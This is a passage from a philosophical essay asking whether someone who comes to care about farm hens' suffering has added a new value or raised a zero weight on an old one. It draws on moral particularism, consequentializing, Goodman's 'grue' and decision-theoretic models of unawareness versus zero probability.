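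Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral reasons in general depend on context in this way, a view called holism about reasons. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, quotes his claim that "every consideration is capable of having its practical polarity reversed by changes in context." In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. Holism is only a claim about what is possible for any consideration, so it is compatible with some considerations, perhaps including suffering, in fact always counting in the same direction.

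Dancy's holism also distinguishes reasons from conditions called "enablers" and "disablers". An enabler helps a feature count as a reason without being part of that reason, and a disabler stops it from counting (Tsu 2018, *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness*). A person could therefore acquire a concern about cruelty without giving cruelty any value or disvalue of its own.

For example, she might come to think that sadistic pleasure is worth nothing. According to the essay *Evil pleasure*, the claim that people don't benefit from sadistic satisfaction is ancient and probably still widely held, though few of its supporters argue for it. Leaving aside the harm to the victim, innocent pleasure is now worth 5 to her and the other three acts in the table are worth 0. The test counts this as an addition relative to pleasure alone, because she prefers one of two equally pleasant acts.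 But we can't describe it as a rise in the weight on cruelty, because cruelty lowers the value of an act by 5 if there is pleasure and makes no difference if there is none.

### Putting the sum back

Someone who thinks goodness is additive can reply that we should score a more specific feature than pleasure. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, starting from ultimate bearers of value, such as the things a person desires for their own sake. Someone who accepts this could say that pleasure as such was never an ultimate bearer.

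Oddie does something similar with the Kantian example. He replaces happiness with "just deserts", which a person receives if she is virtuous and happy or vicious and unhappy. Brown gives the four combinations illustrative values of 6 for virtuous and happy, 4 for virtuous and unhappy, 2 for vicious and unhappy, and 0 for vicious and happy. Assigning 4 to virtue and 2 to just deserts gives these totals.

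The same method works for cruelty. Let fitting pleasure be the amount of pleasure if the act is innocent, and minus that amount if it is cruel. If cruelty itself is worth −6, adding fitting pleasure gives all four values in the table. Dietrich and List suggest handling apparent violations of axiom 2 in this way, by combining some of the dimensions into a single "composite" one.

The remedy lets us write her new values as a sum, but we can no longer write her old values that way. She used to rank acts by pleasure alone, which in terms of the new features means that more fitting pleasure made an innocent act better and a cruel act worse. We can't keep ordinary pleasure as a third dimension, because the amount of pleasure and whether the act is cruel already determine the amount of fitting pleasure.

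No other choice of features avoids this problem for the four acts in the table. As Brown shows for the Kantian example, there are only three ways to divide four cases by two independent yes-or-no features. Here the possible features are whether there is pleasure, whether the act is cruel, and whether the two fit, meaning that there is pleasure if and only if the act isn't cruel. If we choose cruelty and fit, her new ranking is a sum but her old one isn't. If we choose pleasure and either of the others, the reverse is true. The zero-weight rewriting requires both rankings to be sums of the same features.

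We could instead merge pleasure and cruelty into one dimension and give each combination of the two any value, since Dietrich and List's model allows a dimension to have several components. Both rankings would then be sums with a single term, but moving from one to the other would mean replacing that term's value function, not changing a weight from zero. Oddie excludes this solution by requiring at least two factors. His method also fails for someone who thinks that sadistic pleasure is worth nothing. Her values are what he calls "absolutist", meaning that one combination is better than the other three, which are equally good. No pair of independent features turns such values into a sum.

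Brown thinks that Oddie's conditions are arbitrary and that a more careful definition makes additivity compatible with any values at all. He takes the parts of a case to be propositions about it and adds up only parts that don't overlap. The smallest parts are then denials. For the first cruelty table, "it was not an innocent act without pleasure" gets −4, "it was not an innocent act with pleasure" gets −9, "it was not a cruel act without pleasure" gets 2, and "it was not a cruel act with pleasure" gets 7. For an innocent act with pleasure, all of these except the second are true, and −4 + 2 + 7 is 5, which matches the table. The sums for the other three acts also match.

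Brown concludes that additivity among propositions places no significant constraint on ethics. By additivity he means only that the values of the parts sum to the value of the whole, and he finds it very implausible that the values of such small parts explain the value of the whole. Modelling a new concern as an old one with zero weight requires more than matching totals, because it implies that the person had the concern all along, but nobody has ever acquired, for example, a concern that acts should not be innocent acts without pleasure.

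Others keep the sum by letting the values of the parts vary. *Benefits, Holism, and the Aggregation of Value* (2008) argues that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of the values of its constituents, if we evaluate them "in situ". The same 5 units of pleasure can then contribute 5 to the value of an innocent act and −5 to the value of a cruel one. This may be a good account of value, but it lacks the fixed value functions that let us compare weights before and after a change.

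In their later article, Dietrich and List no longer require the sum, because they want to allow the effect of one property to depend on which others are salient. They require only a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. A suitable ranking here puts pleasure without cruelty first, then neither, then cruelty without pleasure, and both last. This ranking gives the person's old preferences if only pleasure is salient, and her new ones once cruelty is salient too. We can therefore say that she acquired a concern about cruelty, but there is no longer any weight that could have risen from zero.

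Even this more permissive model is sensitive to how we describe her concern. Under its weaker version of axiom 2, a newly salient property can't change her preference between two options that both lack it. Her preference between two cruel acts may reverse when cruelty becomes salient, because both acts have that property. If we call the new property "innocence" instead, both acts lack it, and the axiom rules out the same reversal.

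## Which features may count as dimensions

The test for an addition compares options that agree on every feature in the feature set, so its result depends on which features we include. Suppose we include "being farm A, on offer in the spring of the tenth year". No other option can share that feature. If every option has a feature like this, no two options agree on every feature, and no change of values can be an addition. The test therefore needs a rule that excludes such features. Moral philosophers ran into the same problem when they asked whether every moral theory is a form of consequentialism.

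### Recasting moral theories as consequentialist

Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics object that breaking a promise can be wrong even if it would make people slightly happier. A consequentialist can reply that the broken promise is itself a bad part of the outcome. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's general recipe from 1993, which is to take whatever features of an action are relevant according to the theory and build them into the consequences. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this works for any plausible theory.

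The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls one version of the recipe the Footian Procedure. We rank the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. The ranking reproduces the theory's verdicts almost too easily, because we built it from them, much as we built the added feature A(x) from the values it was supposed to explain. We can also use the method to turn utilitarianism into a kind of Kantianism, if we assume that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure minus pain.

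Amartya Sen gives an example that is hard to treat this way. A dinner guest offered a big, a medium and a small slice of cake may politely take the medium or the small one. If only the medium and small slices are left, she must take the small one to be polite. No single ranking of the slices gives both results, because the medium slice would have to rank equal to the small one in the first case and below it in the second.

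We could get around this by describing the options more fully, so that taking the medium slice when there is a bigger one counts as a different option from taking it when there isn't. But if every description includes the whole context, each option can occur only once, and we can represent any set of verdicts by ranking the permitted options above the forbidden ones. Dietrich and List (2017) prove this in *What Matters and How it Matters* and add that the resulting ranking is uninformative, since it only restates the verdicts.

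Brown keeps the outcomes fixed and finds that consequentialism then rules out some theories, such as a "satisficing" theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. If three acts would produce 100, 80 and 120 units, the act that produces 80 is wrong, because it falls short of 96. If the third act would produce 60 instead of 120, the acts that produce 80 and 100 are both right. No single ranking can match both results, because it would have to put 80 below 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second. Brown thinks this is good news for consequentialists, because it shows that their view has some content.

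His result depends on the same outcome appearing in more than one choice. He concedes that if we considered only choices that people could really face, two agents might never choose between the same possible worlds. His condition that a theory must treat all agents alike would then rule nothing out. According to *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, the recipe fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. Either the new version leaves out features that matter in the original theory, and gets some verdicts wrong, or it includes them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

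The zero-weight rewriting has the same problem. It sometimes fails when different options can share features, as it did for pleasure and cruelty. We can always find weights that fit if each feature belongs to only one option on one occasion, but we learn nothing from them about what the person cared about.

### Which properties matter and how they matter

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by two parameters: which properties matter in each context, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties at least weakly outweigh those of every available alternative. Some properties, such as politeness, belong to an option only in relation to its context. Taking the medium slice is polite if there is a bigger one and impolite if there isn't, so a theory on which only politeness matters gives the right verdict in both of Sen's cases without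 redescribing the cake.

In terms of these two parameters, an addition would change which properties matter, and a reweighting would change how they matter. The farm-chooser's verdicts fit both descriptions. Perhaps only output used to matter and now suffering does too, while how sets of properties outweigh each other has stayed the same. Or perhaps both were always on the list of properties that matter, but the weighing used to ignore any difference in suffering. In either case, farm A is the right choice before the change and farm B afterwards.

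Dietrich and List call this problem "the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where deontic content means a theory's verdicts about which acts are permissible. They compare it to W. V. Quine's claim that rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations. One of their examples is egoism, the theory that each agent should maximise his or her own welfare. We can say either that a different property matters for each agent, such as Ann's welfare for Ann and Ben's for Ben, or that the same property, the agent's own welfare, matters for everyone, and the verdicts will be identical.

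They also prove that for any theory in their framework on which different properties matter in different contexts, there is another theory with the same verdicts on which the same properties matter in every context. These properties may have to include some that refer to the context. If we treat the periods before and after someone's change of mind as two contexts, we can always describe her as having had the same concerns throughout, although her constant concern may be something like "suffering, if I have visited a farm".

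Dreier thinks little is at stake when two theories agree in all their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this position with boiling water, whose temperature we can give as 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. His position resembles instrumentalism about science, the view that theories are tools for fitting observations. Some philosophers consequentialize only for practical reasons. Seth Lazar, for example, does so to apply decision theory to his non-consequentialist view when the agent has imperfect information.

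Dietrich and List side with the realists, who think at most one of the rival explanations is correct. They quote Portmore's remark that moral theories "are in the business of specifying what makes acts right". They argue that anyone who cares about reasons should want a representation of a theory to capture its reasons as well as its verdicts.

The instrumentalist is right if we only want to calculate which farm she will choose. But people who say that a new concern was there all along are usually making a claim about the person. If they turn to instrumentalism when challenged, they have to give up that claim, though they can still keep the zero weight in the formula.

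Realists also have trouble saying what makes a property the one that matters. A model of Schwarz's coffee drinker that selects only the colour of the cups predicts her preference just as well as one that selects the taste. Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property "selected". If they define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference, they can't then use selected properties to explain what a reason is.

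Even a list of the farm-chooser's reasons would not settle which features count as dimensions. Schwarz points out that rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, although the person carrying it may care only about staying warm and dry, not about rain. Rain matters to her choice because it affects whether the umbrella will help. So a new reason need not be a new dimension. If the farm-chooser learns that wire floors injure hens' feet, wire floors become a reason to avoid a farm. But if she already cared about the hens' suffering, she has only learned more about what causes it.

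### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's way of limiting the features comes from a debate about inconsistent preferences. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* sets out his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle, which decision theory forbids. Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, the circle disappears. His order of preference, from best to worst, is then staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering.

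If we allow every such division, however, nobody can have circular preferences, because we can always divide an outcome to break the circle. Broome suggests two remedies. Under his principle of individuation, we count two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could justify a preference. Under his requirement of indifference, we may divide outcomes more finely, but a rational person must be indifferent between them unless they differ in that way.

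These remedies match the two descriptions of the farm-chooser's old values. If the fear of looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference, the principle of individuation removes the difference between Maurice's two ways of staying at home, while the requirement of indifference keeps the difference but in effect gives it zero weight. Both remedies rule out his circular preferences.

As a rule for feature sets, the principle excludes the colour of the cups, if colour gives nobody a reason to prefer a drink, and it also excludes being on offer in a particular spring. It includes suffering, provided that suffering can justify a preference between farms, whether or not the farm-chooser had ever thought about animals. Relative to the resulting set, she reweighted an existing dimension.

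But the proviso is the moral judgement in dispute. Someone who thinks that a hen's suffering gives nobody a reason for anything will treat two farms with the same output as the same outcome. In his view, the farm-chooser has begun to prefer one of two outcomes that don't differ in any relevant way. He and the farm-chooser's supporters would have to settle their moral disagreement before they could agree on whether she had added a concern.

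The principle also fails for irrational concerns. Suppose someone starts to prefer farms with an even number of hens, and nothing could make this preference rational. The principle then doesn't let us distinguish farms by whether they have an even number of hens, but we need that distinction to describe how her preferences changed.

### Natural and gerrymandered features

We might avoid these difficulties with a rule that doesn't mention reasons. Nelson Goodman showed why we need such a rule for beliefs in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. We still expect the next emerald to be green, and the past observations alone can't explain why.

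We can give the farm-chooser a value of the same kind. Let the "merit" of a farm be its output until the day she changes her mind, and its output minus suffering from then on. She has always valued only merit, with a constant weight of 1. This is obviously a trick, but we can't exclude merit just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman pointed out that someone who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" has to mention the time to define "green". Suffering and net benefit are similarly symmetrical, since each is output minus the other.

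David Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language we use to describe them. A few, perhaps mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and the others are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of those few. Dietrich and List mention naturalness as one possible limit on the properties that a moral theory may use, along with simplicity and salience to humans. Any of these limits would exclude a property such as "being option x in context K".

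A naturalness rule would exclude merit too. It would probably favour suffering over net benefit, which combines eggs with pain. But it wouldn't help with the coffee drinker, since the redness of a cup is about as natural as the taste of coffee.

Applying the rule requires no moral judgement, but people care about many things that are not natural in Lewis's sense. A definition of politeness or of a broken promise in physical terms would be impractically long, while the mass of a hen is a very natural property that rarely matters morally to anyone. If we use salience to humans instead, politeness and promises would count. But salience changes over time, and the suffering of farm animals has become more salient to many people. We would then have to decide whose sense of salience to use, and at what date.

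### The agent's own concepts

The remaining option is to admit the features that the agent herself could represent before the change. A reply to Broome gives some support to starting from the agent. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the example of Maurice against "moderate Humeans", who think that no preference is irrational on its own but that some combinations are. He argues that they can't accept either of his remedies, so their ban on circular preferences rules nothing out. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that decision theory takes the agent's description of the options for granted, so it can't tell us whether Maurice's description is legitimate.

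Dreier proposes asking Maurice whether he cares about how choosing mountaineering relates to the alternative of staying at home. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he merely hadn't noticed that they were circular, they aren't. Dreier also suggests checking whether Maurice would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, a choice nobody could ever face but Maurice can imagine.

The essay's objection is the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but for a different reason: Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case, the outcome we need to divide is the trip to Rome. She loves skiing and may well prefer the mountains to staying at home whatever the alternative was, so she would fail Dreier's check even though her preferences make sense. As with the coffee and the cups, we can't tell from the pattern of choices which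 feature matters.

A rule based on the agent's concepts needs no judgement about whether the concern is justified. It would count an even number of hens as a dimension, since anyone can think of that, but would normally exclude merit, because people don't think in such terms. It would also count the colour of the cups, but the coffee drinker can see the colours and is indifferent to them, so a weight of zero describes her correctly.

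Under this rule, the same change can be an addition in one person and a reweighting in another. To tell which, we need evidence of how the person thought beforehand, and a record of their choices may not show this. We also have to decide what "could represent" means. Someone who has the concepts of a hen and of suffering can form the thought that hens suffer, even if she never has. Most concern for animals will count as a reweighting if that ability is enough, but much more of it will count as an addition if she must actually have had the thought.

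### The widening of concern to animals

Suppose the farm-chooser used to score each farm by its output minus its workers' suffering. The workers suffer 1 unit on farm A and 2 on farm B, so her old totals are 9 and 5. She now also subtracts the hens' suffering, which is 8 units on farm A and 2 on farm B, so her new totals are 1 and 3. At least three descriptions of her change give these totals.

| Description | Her values before | What changed |
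|---|---|---|
| Many welfare dimensions | output − workers' suffering − 0 × hens' suffering | The weight on hens' suffering rose from 0 to 1 |
| One welfare dimension | output − suffering of all who count, meaning the workers | Hens joined those who count |
| Corrected belief | output − suffering of all who can suffer | She found out that hens can suffer |

Only the first of these is a zero-weight rewriting. With one welfare dimension, the weight on suffering stays at 1, but farm A's measured suffering rises from 1 to 9 because we now include the hens. If she has corrected a belief, her values haven't changed.

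We can sometimes tell these descriptions apart. If she had only been mistaken about the facts, she would have agreed beforehand that hens' pain would matter if they felt any. With one dimension, a unit of a hen's suffering must count as much as a unit of a worker's once hens are included. If she gives the hen's suffering a tenth of the weight, we need separate dimensions or a different way of comparing the suffering of hens and workers. But having only one dimension doesn't make a description better supported. Dietrich and List show that we can turn any theory with many relevant properties into a theory with one by combining the old properties into new ones, although these may be gerrymandered.

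Jeremy Bentham's footnote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) can be described with one dimension. Bentham asks what could justify leaving animals at the mercy of their tormentors. He rejects the number of their legs, and also reason and speech, because a grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. He says the question that matters is "Can they suffer?" His theory already measured everything in pleasure and pain, so he was not proposing a new kind of value. He even defended eating animals, arguing in part that a death at human hands could be quicker and less painful than a natural one.

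Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) also suggests a single dimension that comes to include more and more beings. Singer argues that altruism began with relatives and members of the same group, and that reasoning extended it. People who have to justify their conduct to others need reasons that don't depend on whose interests are at stake, and such reasons also apply beyond the tribe and the species. This argument is about where concern should end up, and people's concern could still have grown through many separate increases, with one group gaining a little weight at a time, as in the first description.

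Some of Descartes's followers believed that animals felt nothing, and Nicolas Malebranche wrote that they cry without pain. Scholars disagree about whether Descartes shared this view. If Malebranche had become convinced that dogs feel pain and had begun to treat them kindly for that reason, the third description would be enough. But if he had remained indifferent despite being convinced, any later kindness would require a change in his values.

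Broome's principle supports a single dimension if species alone can't make it rational to prefer one outcome to another. A unit of pain in a hen and an equal unit in a worker then count as the same outcome. If species can make such a preference rational, the two pains belong in separate dimensions. Singer and his critics disagree about whether it can, so we can't use the principle to choose between the two descriptions until we know which side is right.

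Naturalness also gives some support to treating suffering as a single dimension. "Suffering, if the sufferer is human" is a little like "grue", with a species boundary instead of a date, and suffering without the restriction is simpler. But a species is a recognised biological kind, so the restricted feature is only mildly contrived. Naturalness also cannot show that the boundary is morally arbitrary. "The welfare of my own children" is no more natural than the restricted feature, yet most people think parents may give it extra weight.

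If we go by the agent's own concepts, different people need different descriptions. Malebranche would have corrected a belief. A Benthamite who noticed that he had been leaving animals out would have extended a measure he already used. A farmer who knew that his hens suffered and decided that it didn't matter would have had a separate dimension for their suffering, with a weight of zero. If he later started to care, the zero-weight rewriting would describe the change accurately.

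## Giving something no weight and not having thought of it

A weight of zero suits a farmer who has considered his hens' suffering and dismissed it, but it is less clear whether it suits one who has never thought about it. Economists have studied a similar question about beliefs, which is whether someone who has never thought of a possibility in effect gives it a probability of zero. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who called the view that she does "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature and admitted not knowing whether it was true.

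### Null events and unawareness

In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The total, called expected utility, is also a weighted sum, with states of the world in place of features and probabilities in place of weights. An event, such as a lawsuit against a firm, is a set of these states.

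A null event is the counterpart of a feature with zero weight. An event is null for a person if she never cares what her options would yield if it happened. More exactly, let fEg be the option that yields what f yields if E happens and what g yields if it doesn't. E is null if she is indifferent between fEg and hEg for all f, g and h. Someone who maximises expected utility treats an event as null if and only if she gives it probability zero.

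Schipper describes unawareness as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor who was unaware of AIDS fifty years earlier. They mean that the possibility of such a disease had not occurred to her. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

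One difference between unawareness and probability zero is how they apply to an event's negation. Someone who can't conceive of a lawsuit can't conceive of there being no lawsuit either, so a person is unaware of an event exactly when she is unaware of its negation. But the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, so they can't both be zero. Someone who gives a lawsuit probability zero is certain that there won't be one, while someone who has never thought of lawsuits isn't certain of anything about them.

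Schipper shows how this could affect choices. Someone wants to buy a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and she can choose from three contracts that differ only in the small print. The table shows what each contract would be worth to her.

| | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract 1: the buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit | 80 | 100 |
| Contract 2: the seller bears it | 100 | 100 |
| Contract 3: the seller bears it, but the buyer pays compensation if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 |

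If she gives the lawsuit probability zero, she is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 and prefers both to contract 3. If she is certain that there will be a lawsuit, she is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and likes contract 1 least. If she has missed the clauses about lawsuits, she thinks each contract is worth 100 and is indifferent between all three. No probability could explain this indifference, because she would value contracts 1 and 2 equally only if she gave the lawsuit probability 0, and contracts 2 and 3 equally only if she gave it probability 1.

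Schipper proves a general version of this result. Under his assumptions about preferences, a person is unaware of an event if and only if her choices treat both the event and its negation as null. She gives the event probability zero if and only if her choices treat the event, but not its negation, as null. He reached the same characterisation of unawareness in *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2011), using a model whose states also describe what the person knows and prefers. Dekel and colleagues, however, find symmetry appealing but not obviously essential to the definition of unawareness, and their main result doesn't depend on it.

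### Why ordinary states leave no room for unawareness

That result concerns the standard way of modelling knowledge, which starts with a set of states, each of them a complete description of how the world might be. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set of states in which she is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms:

Plausibility: if she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.

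KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.

AU introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models also assume "necessitation", which means that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Dekel and colleagues prove that adding this assumption means the agent is never unaware of anything. Suppose she were unaware of E. By AU introspection, she would also be unaware of the event U(E). By plausibility, she would then not know that she doesn't know U(E). But by KU introspection she never knows U(E), so "she doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state. By necessitation, she therefore knows that she doesn't know U(E), which is a contradiction.

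Weaker assumptions don't help much. If we replace necessitation with the assumption that an agent knows whatever follows from something she knows, then an agent who is unaware of a single event knows nothing. A further theorem assumes only that if an agent is aware of an event, she knows trivial truths about it, such as that the event implies itself. Under that assumption, an agent who is unaware of one event must be unaware of every event.

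Some economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting the agent be bad at drawing inferences. Dekel and colleagues discuss an example involving Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a canine one. Neither animal makes a sound, but Watson fails to conclude that there was no intruder. According to the model, he doesn't know that there was a human intruder, doesn't know that he doesn't know, and so on indefinitely, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But the model also implies that he is aware that he is unaware of it. This is absurd, because that awareness would require him to think about human intruders.

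Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of states in these models as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent has never thought of a lawsuit, "there will be a lawsuit" should be neither true nor false in the states she considers possible, but it has to be either true or false in the analyst's states.

Other researchers dispute how much the theorem proves. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and defends standard models of two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard states but revises necessitation. Schipper takes the more common approach of replacing the single set of states with several, some with a richer vocabulary than others. The states in the poorer sets are described without reference to lawsuits, so for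 a person whose beliefs are confined to one of those sets, the probability of a lawsuit is undefined, not zero.

Whichever side is right about the theorem, a list of features can likewise serve as the analyst's description of the options, the chooser's, or both. When an analyst writes the farm-chooser's old values as 1 × output − 0 × suffering, output and suffering are the features he uses to describe farms. If he also treats them as her description, he assumes that she could describe farms as fully as he can.

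### Pure and partial unawareness

Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, compares a person's bets before and after she becomes aware of something. In one example, Bob, who has never thought of earthquakes, considers a bet that pays him $10 if it rains and costs him $10 if it doesn't. If he assumes that he will win whenever it rains, whatever else happens, Li calls this pure unawareness. When Bob learns about earthquakes, he can divide "rain" into rain with an earthquake and rain without one, and the two probabilities add up to his old probability of rain. He can now bet on earthquakes, but his old beliefs haven't changed. Li thinks we can't compare his earlier position with giving earthquakes probability zero, because he had no belief about them.

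Bob might instead have taken it for granted that the ground would stay still. Li calls this partial unawareness, and it looks more like a zero probability. Sometimes it is unavoidable, as in her other example, where Alex draws from an urn of red, black and white balls but is unaware of the red ones. A ball can have only one colour, so in thinking about black and white he has already assumed, without realising it, that the ball isn't red.

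Suppose that after learning about the red balls, Alex gives each colour a probability of one third. Li can't work out exactly what he believed earlier, but she can set limits on it by assuming that his old valuation of a bet lies between his present valuations of the most and least favourable ways of completing it. A bet on black might turn out to cover black and red, which together have a probability of two thirds, or black alone, which has a probability of one third. Alex must therefore have given black a probability between one third and two thirds, and the same goes for white. More generally, he gave every event he was aware of at least as high a probability as he gives it now.

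Where he was in that range depends on why he was unaware. If he is colour-blind and red looks black to him, he gave black two thirds. If red looks white to him, he gave black one third.

This means his preferences can reverse. Suppose red looks black to him, he values money in proportion to the amount, and he can choose between winning $10 on black and winning $12 on white. At first the bet on black is worth $6.67 to him and the bet on white $4. Once he knows about red, they are worth $3.33 and $4, so he switches, even though neither bet pays anything on red.

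Someone who had been aware of red and given it probability zero would not have switched. In Li's model, a person who stops ruling red out should still rank two bets as before if they pay the same on red. Her probabilities for black and white therefore fall by the same proportion. If she now gives red one third, black falls from two thirds to four ninths and white from one third to two ninths. The bet on black still has the higher expected payoff, $4.44 against $2.67. But a person whose preferences don't reverse may still have been unaware of red, because an unaware person's probabilities can also happen to fall by the same proportion.

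### A zero-probability model that fits everything

Li nevertheless shows that we can always construct a zero-probability model that matches what an unaware person does. We put the states she first had in mind and the states she has in mind later into one large set, as if they were separate possibilities. At the start she gives all the later states probability zero. When she learns that the truth is among them, she moves all her probability to them.

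For Alex, the large set would contain "black" and "white" as he first thought of them, and "red", "black" and "white" as he thinks of them now. The two groups don't overlap, so his probabilities for the first put no limits on his probabilities for the second. The model fits his switch from black to white, but it would have fitted the opposite switch just as well. Li concludes that the model has no content unless we add assumptions about unawareness, which "defeats the very purpose" of using probability zero instead.

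Schipper similarly merges his separate sets of states and gives probability zero to every state that the person doesn't reason about. This model predicts the same choices as his original model, but he calls its probabilities "impersonal" because the person couldn't reason with them herself. She would have to think about an event to say that she gave it probability zero because she was unaware of it.

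The difference construction also fits any change of values, and its zero weight is impersonal in Schipper's sense. Before the farm-chooser had thought about hens, she could not have said that their suffering had no weight for her.

### From probabilities to weights

These theorems are about beliefs. They apply to values only by analogy, and the analogy fails in one important respect. If a person gives a lawsuit probability 0, she has to give the absence of a lawsuit probability 1, but weights follow no such rule. If the farm-chooser doesn't care whether hens suffer, she doesn't care whether they are free from suffering either, because both describe the same difference between farms. So a value that someone has considered and given zero weight shows the same pattern that identified unawareness in the buyer of the firm, and no third contract could distinguish zero weight from unawareness.

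The two cases still differ in what the person can distinguish. If she gives suffering zero weight, she can tell apart two farms that differ only in how much their hens suffer, but she is indifferent between them. If she has never conceived of hens suffering, she doesn't have two such farms in mind, and we might say that she has no ranking of them. A common test in philosophy for telling indifference from a missing ranking doesn't work here. The test is to improve one option slightly, which should settle the choice only for someone who was indifferent. But if one farm's output rises a little, the unaware person will choose it too, because output is all she sees.

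The counterpart of partial unawareness is a tacit default. Suppose the farm-chooser has always pictured a farm as a place where hens scratch about in a yard, which would put their suffering at 2, and she has never thought that it could vary. If what she likes about farms depends on this picture, her old values could have been output minus suffering, with suffering fixed at 2. The table compares her with someone who has considered suffering and dismissed it, and with someone who has no view of it.

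| Her position before | Old totals for farms A and B | After she learns how the hens live |
|---|---|---|
| Considered suffering and gave it no weight | 10 and 7 | 10 and 7, unless she changes her mind |
| Had no view of suffering | 10 and 7 | Unsettled until she forms a view |
| Tacitly assumed that suffering was always 2 | 8 and 5 | 2 and 5, with no change in her values |

All three prefer farm A by three points at first. If suffering comes up later, we have some reason to expect the person who dismissed it to stay with farm A, and some reason to expect the one with the tacit default to switch to farm B. We can't predict much about the one who had no view. An analyst who writes a zero for all three loses this information.

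The options that occur to them may also differ. Li's example is Charlie, who is deciding whether to walk in the park. He is unaware that it might rain, so he doesn't think of taking an umbrella, which might be his best option. Similarly, someone who has never thought of the hens' suffering won't consider buying farm A and rebuilding the hen houses to relieve it. Someone who has dismissed their suffering can think of this option, but she will reject it as a waste of money. A list of the options each person considered could therefore help us tell them apart, even if both buy farm A as it stands.

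### Whether old weights keep their proportions

If the farm-chooser acquires a concern for hens, we might expect her old concerns to keep their relative importance. Decision theorists have defended such a rule for probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that in the usual Bayesian account a person learns by ruling possibilities out, so the set of possibilities she considers can only shrink. They model how it grows, using states that each specify the consequence of every available act. Two acts and two known consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine.

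Under their rule, adding new states lowers the probabilities of the old ones but keeps the ratios between them the same. Suppose she gave the four old states 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and now gives the five new states a total of 0.5. The old states then get 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The model determines how the old states should share the remaining probability, but not how much the new states should get.

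Karni and Vierø apply the same rule when a person comes to believe in something she had thought impossible. Their example is the French hospitals in Panama, where doctors stood bed legs in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls, but nobody yet knew of the connection. Karni and Vierø treat such a link as conceivable but null, meaning that it had zero probability, whereas a new consequence enlarges the set of conceivable states. In this model the ratios stay the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether a person had given something zero probability or had been unaware of it.

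The corresponding rule for values would be that a new concern reduces all the old weights by the same proportion. If the farm-chooser gave output a weight of 0.6 and the farm's beauty 0.4, and now gives suffering 0.25, output falls to 0.45 and beauty to 0.3, still in a ratio of three to two. Dietrich and List's model of salient dimensions requires this, and it is a sensible default when the new concern is unrelated to the old ones. Learning that hens suffer gives her no obvious reason to care less about beauty relative to output.

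But the theorems about probabilities don't establish the rule for values. Karni and Vierø assume that the person's ranking of lotteries over the old consequences stays the same when she discovers new ones, which amounts to assuming that she values the old consequences as before. Schipper also considers a version of his model in which awareness doesn't affect utilities, but he thinks that in reality this condition may hold only "in rather special cases".

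The rule for values fails when an old feature has been a proxy for the new one. Suppose the farm-chooser used to score farms by output plus open pasture, with a weight of 1 on each. Once she can think about animal suffering separately, she realises that half of what she liked about pasture was that the animals on it seemed content. If she now subtracts suffering and keeps the full weight on pasture, she counts their contentment twice. She would do better to halve the weight on pasture and leave output at 1. The ratio of output's weight to pasture's then changes from 1:1 to 2:1, although she has not been irrational. She is like Alex, whose "black" had included the red balls.

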